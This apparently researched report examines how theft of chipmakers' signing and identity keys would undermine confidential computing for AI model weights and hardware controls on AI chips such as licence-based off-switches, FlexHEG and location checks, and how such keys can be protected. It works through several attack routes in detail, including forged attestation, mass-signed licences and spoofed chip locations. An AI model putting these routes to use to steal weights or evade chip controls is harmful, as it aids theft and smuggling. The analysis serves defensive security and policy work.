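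An outside criminal probably has easier methods than forging an attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service. If Amazon's key service holds the master key, the attacker can find the encrypted weights, change the rule about who may decrypt them, and decrypt them without a stolen chip key or an attestation report.

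Developers can run the key service inside a TEE to stop an administrator from changing its rules. But a model that runs on many servers still needs its key delivered to each one. If the service uses attestation to decide which servers qualify, an attacker could still get the key with a forged report.

An insider at the cloud company already has much of what the attack requires and mainly lacks the keys needed for the forgery. A state could steal those keys from the chipmaker and recruit an insider. It might also have power over a data centre in its territory.

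A customer can be even better placed than an insider to steal model weights. In June 2026, Nvidia published a design in which AI developers deliver encrypted models to machines on a customer's own premises. The customer receives the encrypted weights as part of the service, connects legitimately to the key service, and has physical access to listed machines in the right building. Attestation is then the main technical barrier keeping the customer from the decrypted weights.

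### Who relies on confidential computing?

#### RAND's security levels

Much of the planning for protecting weights uses a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. It also defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could withstand:

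- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional criminals making opportunistic attempts
- **SL3:** organised crime groups and insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by leading state hacking groups
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the conditions, the TEE must resist physical attacks, generate and keep the weights' encryption key itself, and run only audited and signed code. SecurityWeek reported that in 2024 RAND thought the hardware and other measures for the highest levels could take five years to put in place.

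Current chips do not meet the first condition because their makers exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on a TEE in the CPU, whereas they want the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host. They define the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker would surely consider the chipmaker as a target. The draft treats hardware suppliers as a risk to assess and, where feasible, diversify, but it still relies on the identity that the maker puts into each accelerator. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean either company has adopted it.

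#### Anthropic and OpenAI

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude. It lists stolen attestation keys and attacks through hardware vendors as risks, but does not name the chipmaker among its three parties. It makes the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the root of trust's private key has not leaked. Amazon can reasonably guarantee this for Nitro, the TEE system it designs itself and the source of many of the paper's examples, but a cloud company that buys its chips from Intel and Nvidia cannot know whether those companies' keys are safe.

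OpenAI proposed six security measures for AI infrastructure in May 2024. One was to have GPUs prove their identity cryptographically and to keep weights encrypted until they are loaded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. This implies trust in whoever certifies the GPUs, though the proposal doesn't name the chipmaker as a trusted party. There is little public evidence of how far OpenAI has carried out the plan. The work seems to be continuing, since OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions matching new hardware to the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements".

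For the infrastructure it develops with other countries, OpenAI promises to control access through its direct approval and to review each deployment, because some models may be too risky for some locations. If OpenAI used attestation to enforce that approval, a forged report could bypass it.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that by mid-2027 both companies will launch services that keep prompts secret even from the provider. The post points out that these services can also protect model weights, because a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' prompts. A single forged identity could therefore threaten both the weights and the prompts.

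#### Apple and Google

Apple has given the most explicit public answer to the risk of a compromised chipmaker. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. When the service launched in 2024, it ran only on Apple's chips, so users had to trust Apple as both chipmaker and operator. In June 2026, Apple began extending it to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

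Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, and can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection. Someone who stole only Nvidia's keys should therefore also need a second vendor's keys, and would have to get a fake machine into the record. Apple does not list which components the two-vendor rule covers, and it said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

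Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs on Google's TPUs, so Google is both the operator and the maker of the accelerator, as Apple is in its original service. A theft of the TPU's keys would therefore be a theft from Google. For Apple's service, Google Cloud (2026) credits Intel and Nvidia as collaborators but does not say what would happen if their keys were stolen.

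#### Businesses that deploy models elsewhere

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses Intel's attestation service for a product that keeps customers' data encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls the service an independent verifier. The service is independent of Cohere and the cloud operator, but when the server has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and checks the chip's evidence.

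Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies using its technology to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. Nvidia says the developers verify the machines themselves and do not have to trust the infrastructure provider. Its list of parties that distrust one another includes model owners, data owners and infrastructure providers, but not Nvidia itself.

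### Does confidential computing concentrate the risk?

Relying on a few chipmakers' keys becomes more dangerous as more companies adopt confidential computing. Apple, SpaceXAI's customers and many cloud users now depend on Nvidia GPUs, usually with an Intel or AMD processor, so a single theft could threaten many of them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on checking the output of AI services, cites dependence on the chip vendor as one reason to avoid TEEs.

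The alternatives are not ready to replace confidential computing. *FlashProve-Next* also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without requiring trust in any chip. In an earlier system, producing the proof took 71 to 93 times as long as the model needed to process the prompt. Such a proof would also leave the prompt readable on the machine that runs the model.

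The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that attestation gives customers a technical guarantee against the cloud provider's staff, rather than only a contractual one. An attacker with a forged identity still needs the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which reports tests by the company Confidential.ai, found that confidential computing slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when answering prompts and by 10–13% during training on eight GPUs. Poor configurations lost 30–40%. If the slowdown is only 1–3%, a developer who already rents servers has a strong case for using confidential computing. If someone stole the chipmaker's keys, that developer would still have the cloud company's guards, staff checks and contracts, much as it would without confidential computing.

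The argument is weaker for a developer who uses attestation to justify putting weights somewhere it would otherwise consider unsafe, such as a customer's building or a data centre in a country it distrusts. There, the owner of the machines may be the one who most wants the weights, so the older safeguards offer little protection if the chipmaker's keys are stolen.

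## How would stolen keys undermine hardware controls on AI chips?

Export rules govern who may buy the most powerful AI chips, but governments have few ways to check what happens to a chip after it is sold. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip to report, verify or restrict its use. Researchers and lawmakers mainly want chips to do one of three things: prove roughly where they are, which would expose smuggling; measure how much computing they do and stop without a valid licence; or prove that their owner is keeping to an agreement between states, such as a limit on the size of AI models. Only location checks seem to be in commercial use so far.

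### When the chip's owner is the adversary

Confidential computing protects a remote customer from whoever runs the machine, while hardware controls protect a regulator or a foreign government from the machine's owner, who can open chips, experiment on them and destroy a few to learn how they work. Guards at the data centre won't prevent this, because they work for the owner. The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. In a more ambitious version of the threat model, a state openly attacks chips in its own laboratory and may have helped design or manufacture them.

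A stolen firmware-signing key is also more useful to an owner training a model on restricted chips than to a dishonest cloud operator. The cloud operator's customer may still detect altered firmware through attestation and withhold their data. The owner already has the data and needs nothing from anyone else. If the control works offline, secure boot is the last check, and altered firmware signed with the stolen key will pass it.

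### Licences enforced by firmware

In January 2024, two reports proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date digital licence. One was by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other was by Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Later that year, Petrie worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update:

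1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. The firmware checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
3. The chip records the licence's number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip's clock runs. At zero, the chip halts until it gets a new licence.

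Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100, that is about a week.

With the **regulator's licensing key**, a thief could write licences for any chip. Petrie acknowledges this and suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. The thief may not need to copy the key, because a licence contains nothing that the chip has to supply when the licence is issued. An intruder who could use the regulator's signing machine for one night could therefore sign years of licences in advance. Weekly licences for 10,000 chips over five years would require 2.6 million signatures, which would take about 43 minutes at 1,000 signatures a second.

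In principle, the regulator could replace the stolen key fairly easily, because the matching public key is part of the firmware. But a chip keeps accepting the old firmware, and the old key with it, until its owner raises the minimum version number. Normally, a regulator could refuse new licences to owners who had not done so, but this would not deter an owner who can make licences with the stolen key.

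The **firmware-signing key** is even more powerful. The chipmaker's signature protects the regulator's public key inside the firmware, so a thief who could forge that signature could substitute another public key or remove the licence check. Requiring signatures from more regulators wouldn't help, because the altered firmware need not check them. Petrie writes that the chipmaker must keep this key secure, but offers no equivalent of the multiple signatures that protect licences.

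A stolen **device identity key** would have a smaller effect. Petrie worries that owners might save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, and suggests that chips attest that they have used their old licences before they get more. An owner with a copy of a chip's identity key could forge that attestation.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. According to the product brief that Petrie quotes, the H100 already has firmware verification and rollback protection. The brief also lists "key revocation" among the functions of the external root-of-trust chip, though this does not show whether the GPU itself can retire a stolen key. Petrie thought the work would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Researchers have since lifted the restrictions on Nvidia's CMP 170HX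 mining card without a signing key, which makes that comparison seem less reassuring.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

In the 2025 paper, Petrie moves the control from the firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small security blocks, scattered across the chip, each control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data left or right. A block performs its operation only if it has recently received a valid licence.

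Each block generates a 128-bit random number $r$, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser signs it with a private key $k$ and returns the licence

$$\ell = \mathrm{Sign}_k(r)$$

The block checks $\ell$ with a public key in its own wiring and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation and returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An old licence is useless because it matches an old random number. Petrie puts the chance of a new number matching one of the licences already issued over five years at about $10^{-25}$. (The paper's own assumptions give about a tenth of that.)

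A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

The design is strong against physical attacks because the attacker has to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose someone could disable any one block with a 99% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all the blocks on a chip with 1,000 would be

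$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. A stolen licensing key removes this advantage. Every block with the same public key accepts the same thief's signatures, so the thousandth block is no harder to unlock than the first. Petrie writes that a thief could make unlimited valid licences and "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism".

The paper's countermeasures include quorum signing, hardware security modules (HSMs) and separate keys for different batches of chips. It also recommends hardwiring the public key so that nobody can misconfigure it after manufacture. However, if the private key leaks, the authoriser cannot replace the matching public key on chips already made, a drawback that Petrie does not discuss. The owner of an MSI laptop likewise cannot replace a value stored in its fuses.

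The random number, however, makes brief access to the signing key less useful than it would be in the firmware design. An intruder who spent one night at the signing machine could sign only the numbers that blocks had already generated. The resulting licences would become useless once the chips used up their allowance or lost power.

A stolen firmware-signing key would also achieve much less. A chip's control processor may collect the random numbers and deliver the licences, but the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, so altered firmware could stop a licence from arriving but could not forge one. Design files might be more useful to a thief. Petrie warns that an attacker could look for paths through the chip that no block controls, and the complete layout would show them.

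#### Blocks with secrets of their own

Petrie suggests mixing in other types of block in case somebody breaks the main design's cryptography. Some would share a 256-bit secret key with the authoriser. Others would use no cryptography and would instead store 10,000 secret bits, with the authoriser holding a copy. Each licence for these blocks would reveal the 50 bits that the block requests.

About 100 monthly licences would reveal at most 5,000 bits over five years. An attacker who had recorded them all would typically know 25 bits of the answer to the next request and have to guess the other 25. With a one-second delay between attempts, $2^{25}$ guesses would take about a year.

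These alternative blocks protect against a mathematical breakthrough but weaken the defence against theft. The main block contains only a public key, so neither the chip nor the factory holds a secret worth copying. The alternatives need a database of all their secrets, and Petrie would have a trusted facility program them before the chips leave. An intruder who copied the database could license all of those blocks, much as RSA's attackers could calculate the codes of its customers' tokens. A chip that mixed the types would still be fairly safe, because the thief would also need the main licensing key.

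### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

A licence is a crude way to enforce a treaty, because it either allows a chip to run or does not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, proposes a system called FlexHEG that could enforce more specific rules. It puts the AI chip and its memory into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor can inspect all data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world, sign claims about what the AI chip has done, and optionally enforce a set of rules. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the system wipes its secrets, including the private key that signs those claims. It can also blow many tiny fuses to make the AI chip permanently useless.

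Wiping the key when sensors detect tampering directly counters a state that has a chip in its laboratory, but it protects only the copy of the key inside the enclosure. A thief who copied the key at the factory would still have it after the wipe. A thief who had the key of the authority that certifies these devices could sign claims for an enclosure that did not exist. A cheating state that had the key used to approve the guarantee processor's firmware could presumably install weaker rules without opening the enclosure, so the tamper sensors would have nothing to detect.

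Two features of the proposal could limit the damage. First, the guarantee processor would ideally be a standard, open-source part, so a company other than the AI chip's maker could supply it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, considers both retrofitted and integrated hardware. If the guarantee processor and the AI chip had separate keys, and someone stole only the AI chip's firmware-signing key, the guarantee processor would still monitor the chip independently, though the altered chip might mislead it about the chip's internal state. The second feature is shared control. Petrie's off-switch paper cites the FlexHEG work for schemes that require several parties to agree cryptographically before a chip may run.

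Under a treaty, each side has reason to fear that the other will forge evidence. A state with stolen keys could forge evidence that it was complying, while a state whose companies make the chips could be accused of forging evidence that its rival was cheating. Once a theft became public, even an accurate report of cheating would do little to settle a dispute, because the accused state could claim that the thief had forged it.

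### Location verification

A chip cannot prove its location with a satellite receiver, because an owner could feed the receiver false signals or keep it indoors. The usual proposal is to time its replies instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

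$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, and cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, that is a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but good enough to detect most smuggling to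 China.

Suppose a GPU is approved for use only in Singapore, and a landmark server there times its signed replies. A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the signer is within 300 kilometres. If smugglers have taken the GPU to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply will take at least 17 milliseconds. But if they also have a copy of its device identity key, they can put the copy on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which can reply in 2 milliseconds. The timing check still correctly locates the key, but it locates the chip only if the key exists nowhere else.

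The verifier checks for a response from each particular GPU, so smugglers would need one key for every chip they moved. This makes physically extracting keys much less useful to them than to someone attacking confidential computing, where the key from one genuine processor can support any number of fakes. For the same reason, a chipmaker's database of device secrets would be more useful to a smuggler, if the chipmaker kept one. Nvidia says it kept no private identity keys for the H100.

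A stolen provisioning authority's key would probably not be enough by itself to pass off a fake GPU in Singapore as the missing chip, because the fake's newly certified key would not match the public key that Nvidia has on record for that chip. But a verifier that checked only for a valid certificate and a plausible serial number might miss the substitution.

A stolen firmware-signing key would let an attacker install altered firmware, but that firmware cannot make a signal travel faster. It would help the attacker only if it could read the chip's own signing key and send a copy back to Singapore.

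### Could a thief turn the controls against their owners?

The same theft that unlocks one person's restricted chips may let someone interfere with another person's lawful ones. How easily depends on the design.

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 paper stop by default when approvals cease. They have no "off" command because, the paper explains, nobody could reliably send one to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A forged licence can therefore only add to a chip's allowance. But if the licensing keys were destroyed, every chip that depends on them would soon stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes the keys harder to destroy but gives a thief more copies to target.

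A gang that controlled an authoriser's keys and all the backups could threaten to shut down data centres, whereas the gangs that attacked MSI and Nvidia could threaten only to publish what they had taken. Cutting the connection between the chips and the authoriser would also stop the chips once their licences expired, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically delivered storage devices in reserve.

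In the firmware design, a chip accepts only licences with a higher number than the last, so a forged licence with the highest possible number would presumably make the chip reject all genuine ones afterwards. The attacker would have to get the licence onto the victim's chip, for example by breaking into the system that distributes licences. A thief with the firmware-signing key could cause similar damage with firmware that stops the chip from working, but that is already true of chips without licensing. In FlexHEG, the optional self-destruct function would make such an attack more damaging if firmware could trigger it.

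To track other people's chips, a thief would need the location records held by the service that collects the chips' replies, because a chip's identity key does not reveal where the chip is. An intruder in that service could learn where a country's largest computing clusters are and which companies own them, without any secret from a root of trust.

| Control | Stolen licensing key | Stolen firmware-signing key | Stolen device identity keys |
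|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences (Petrie, 2024) | Unlimited licences, and probably a way to block other owners' chips | Removes the licence check | False evidence that an owner has used up old licences |
| Security blocks (Petrie, 2025) | Unlimited licences, but each needs a fresh number from the chip | Can block licences but not forge them | Little effect on the main design |
| FlexHEG | Depends on who approves the rules | Weaker rules, if the key covers the guarantee processor | False claims of compliance |
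| Location checks | Not applicable | Useful only if firmware can copy the identity key | A chip appears to be wherever the copied key is |

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia objected to built-in controls in August 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a hardwired control creates a single point of failure that attackers will find and the user can't remove. It compares such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company accepts functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software under the user's control.

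Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it so that together they could unlock calls for an authorised wiretap. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws and that the arrangement created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

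The best-known flaw let the chip's users evade government access. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data field that investigators needed to identify a chip's key. After at most a few tens of thousands of guesses, a user could create a false field that the chip accepted, and then make encrypted calls that the government could not unlock. This is better evidence that owners can escape a control than that outsiders can exploit it. No theft of the stored keys is publicly known, but few people ever used the chip, so thieves had little reason to steal the keys.

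Still, Nvidia's general point is sound. A licensing key for all advanced AI chips would be among the most valuable secrets in the world, and the two Petrie papers confirm what its theft would do. But today's chips already have single points of failure, such as Nvidia's firmware-signing key, which a thief could use to disable GPUs that have no kill switch. A licence requirement would add a second organisation that could lose a key and, more importantly, would make chips stop working if that organisation failed.

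Supporters mostly reply that the mechanisms they want are not kill switches. The 2024 CNAS report argued that on-chip controls do not require secret monitoring of users or insecure back doors. Publishing the design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, answers the complaint about secrecy but does not protect the keys.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US bill on location checks and claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip will work), so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

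The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects to location checks, arguing that they would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips. This objection seems much weaker than the one to kill switches. In a location check, the chip signs a random number, which Nvidia's GPUs already do for attestation, and a forged answer doesn't disable any chips. The new risks would come mainly from the extra software on the server and the central record of locations.

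### Law and practice in late 2026

#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In a draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that July, the acceptable ways to keep track of exported chips included:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the US that it still controls the chips
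- location checks through a landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

Stolen chip keys would matter mainly for the landmark checks. An inspector who counts GPUs in a building does not rely on Nvidia's certificates, although a smuggler might try to fool the inspector with dummy hardware. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners might know when to move chips. The same version gives the department up to a year after enactment to require such mechanisms on exported chips.

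In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

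The bill's best route into law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment to the House version whose first step was an assessment of possible mechanisms. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that by July Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in their own version. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their defence bills, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

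On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so none of the three was law.

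Two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, do not depend on chip keys. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. But a sales ban makes smuggling more profitable, which makes anything that defeats a location check more valuable.

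#### Nvidia's own location software

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia introduced the software, which customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company gave no start date for the requirement. It will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the announcement is a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

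Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool judges a GPU's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The open-source tool also verifies the integrity of GPUs cryptographically (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). This check presumably relies on the same attestation as confidential computing. If so, a smuggler with copies of the right identity keys could keep sending normal-looking reports after the GPUs were gone. Without the keys, the reports would stop or show longer delays, and Nvidia could send someone to look.

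The software has no publicly known ability to disable a chip, so the new rule does not contradict Nvidia's position on kill switches. But the rule is in tension with Nvidia's argument that acceptable tools are optional and controlled by the user, because a neocloud in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's chips will no longer have a choice about using the software.

#### China's objections

China has been suspicious of such functions for some time. In July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Within days, Nvidia stated that its chips had no kill switches. A year later, when the three bills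 moved towards the defence package, Beijing condemned the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

No public evidence supports the claim of a backdoor in the H20. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily rule one out, because Nvidia encrypts its firmware and only Nvidia can sign it. The worry would remain even if no one stole the keys, since the American government might order Nvidia to use them. For the same reason, China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that relied on keys held by one American company, however well the company guarded them.

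## How can chipmakers protect their keys and recover from a theft?

A chipmaker has to protect its keys while people and machines are using them. That protection may fail, so the chipmaker also needs a way to make chips and verifiers reject a key that a thief has copied.

### Hardware security modules and offline signing

A chipmaker can keep its private signing key in a hardware security module (HSM). Staff send the HSM the hash of a firmware file and receive a signature, while the key stays inside. An intruder who copies every disk on the network therefore doesn't get the key. The keys that leaked from MSI, by contrast, were ordinary files stored among source code. The chipmaker can back up its key by transferring it, encrypted, to a second HSM in another city.

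The less often a chipmaker needs a key, the more it can isolate the module that holds it. A root authority may sign only a handful of certificates in ten years, so its module can spend nearly all that time switched off in a safe. Firmware needs signing more often. Staff can carry each release into a room with no network connection and sign it there, but this delays every release, including urgent security fixes. A provisioning authority can hardly work offline, because a factory that makes 10,000 chips a day needs 10,000 certificates a day.

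An HSM cannot detect whether the firmware it signs is malicious. In 2020, investigators found that spies had added malicious code to the build system of the American software company SolarWinds. The company signed the infected software with its genuine key and sent it out as an update, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. An intruder at a chipmaker could do the same, or use a stolen login to send a malicious file directly to the HSM for signing.

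The module still limits the harm, because the intruder can sign files only while their access lasts, and each request should leave a record. On a production line, the maker can compare the number of certificates signed with the number of chips finished. If a factory finished 50,000 chips but its module signed 50,040 certificates, the maker needs to investigate the extra 40.

### Quorum signing

Quorum signing requires several people or organisations to approve each signature. For example, five managers in different offices might each hold a share of the firmware-signing key, with any three shares needed to sign. A thief who stole two shares could not sign firmware, and the company could still sign if it lost two.

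One classic method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the key $k$ in a curve with random $a$ and $b$:

$$f(x) = k + ax + bx^2$$

The first manager gets $f(1)$, the second gets $f(2)$, and so on. Three points determine the curve, and $k$ is its value at $x = 0$. Two points are consistent with every possible $k$, so they reveal nothing about $k$. The real arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. The drawback is that the whole key exists in one place, ideally inside an HSM, whenever the managers rebuild it. With newer threshold signatures, the managers compute the signature jointly and never rebuild the key. In both cases the chip receives one ordinary signature, so a maker could introduce quorum signing for chips it has already sold.

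If a thief had a 10% chance of getting each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three would be

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{5-i} \approx 0.9\%$$

compared with 10% for a key in one place. Real shares are less independent than this, since managers who work on the same company network may all fall to one intrusion. Petrie suggests spreading approval of chip licences across separate regulators, for example by requiring two-thirds of them to sign.

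A quorum of honest managers will still sign malicious firmware if they all trust the same hacked build server. A better rule is for each manager to build the firmware separately from source code and compare hashes before approving it. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file.

### Device keys that the maker never has

A thief cannot copy device secrets from a maker that never had them. CHIPS Alliance allows the secret behind a Caliptra chip's identity to come from the chip's own random number generator, an outside source such as an HSM, or a combination of the two.

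If the chip alone generates its secret, the maker has no database of secrets to steal. But a faulty generator could produce guessable secrets, and a maker that never sees them would have trouble noticing. An outside source is easier to test but leaves a copy that the maker must destroy. Combining both sources looks safest, because someone who copied the maker's contribution would still lack the chip's, and the maker's randomness would help protect a chip with a weak generator.

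Generating keys on the chip does not protect the provisioning authority's key, which a thief can use to certify chips that don't exist. It also does not protect keys that the maker builds into the circuits of every chip. CHIPS Alliance says designers must assume that such a key has little value and will have none within a number of quarters. An attacker can take one chip apart to read the key, and nobody will raise the alarm over one missing chip.

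### Public logs of signed firmware

A firmware transparency log is a public list where a maker records the hash of every release. Nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log's operator combines the hashes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash summarises the whole list. To show that a release is in a log of $n$ entries, the operator supplies about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with Caliptra's usual 48-byte hashes.

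The log helps when verifiers reject any firmware that is missing from it. Otherwise, a thief with both the firmware-signing key and the key for reference measurements could get altered firmware through every check. Requiring a log entry would force the thief to publish the altered firmware's hash, where the maker's staff could see a release they never made.

A log helps only if someone monitors it. Its operator could also show different lists to different people, so monitors have to compare the log summaries they receive. A log does not protect against a fake GPU, whose report can contain the hashes of genuine, logged firmware. Logging also reveals little about what the firmware does. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the measurements. But it does not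 publish the source code and the build is not reproducible, so outsiders can inspect the firmware only by reverse engineering it.

Engineers are extending the idea to server hardware. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a conference talk by speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense about a public, append-only log for the firmware of baseboard management controllers. The log would record each software package separately instead of recording the firmware as one large file. Nvidia's GPU firmware seems to have no comparable public log.

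### Open roots of trust

Two open-source projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, publish complete designs for roots of trust. Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into a larger chip, while OpenTitan has produced a separate security chip.

Google began shipping devices with third-party security chips in 2009 and decided by 2014 that it needed its own for higher assurance, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). It then spent six years developing OpenTitan with outside partners before the chipmaker Nuvoton started production. In *OpenTitan Shipping in Production*, an online discussion from March 2026, a former engineer on the project recalls that academic researchers were unusually interested in the design. Some of their work went into the first generation of chips, which could not have happened if the design had been secret.

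Caliptra's developers publish its circuit designs, read-only code, firmware, tests and test results. In the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) says that outside firms also carry out formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit obeys stated rules. NCC Group's public review covered Caliptra's defences against deliberate electrical disturbance. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia govern the project, and CHIPS Alliance says that major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote.

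The silicon for the subsystem costs little. Bryankel puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. At four transistors per gate, the conversion Petrie uses, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01% of the number in an H100. Fitting the subsystem into a chip and testing it probably costs a maker much more than the silicon does.

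#### A second signature from the owner

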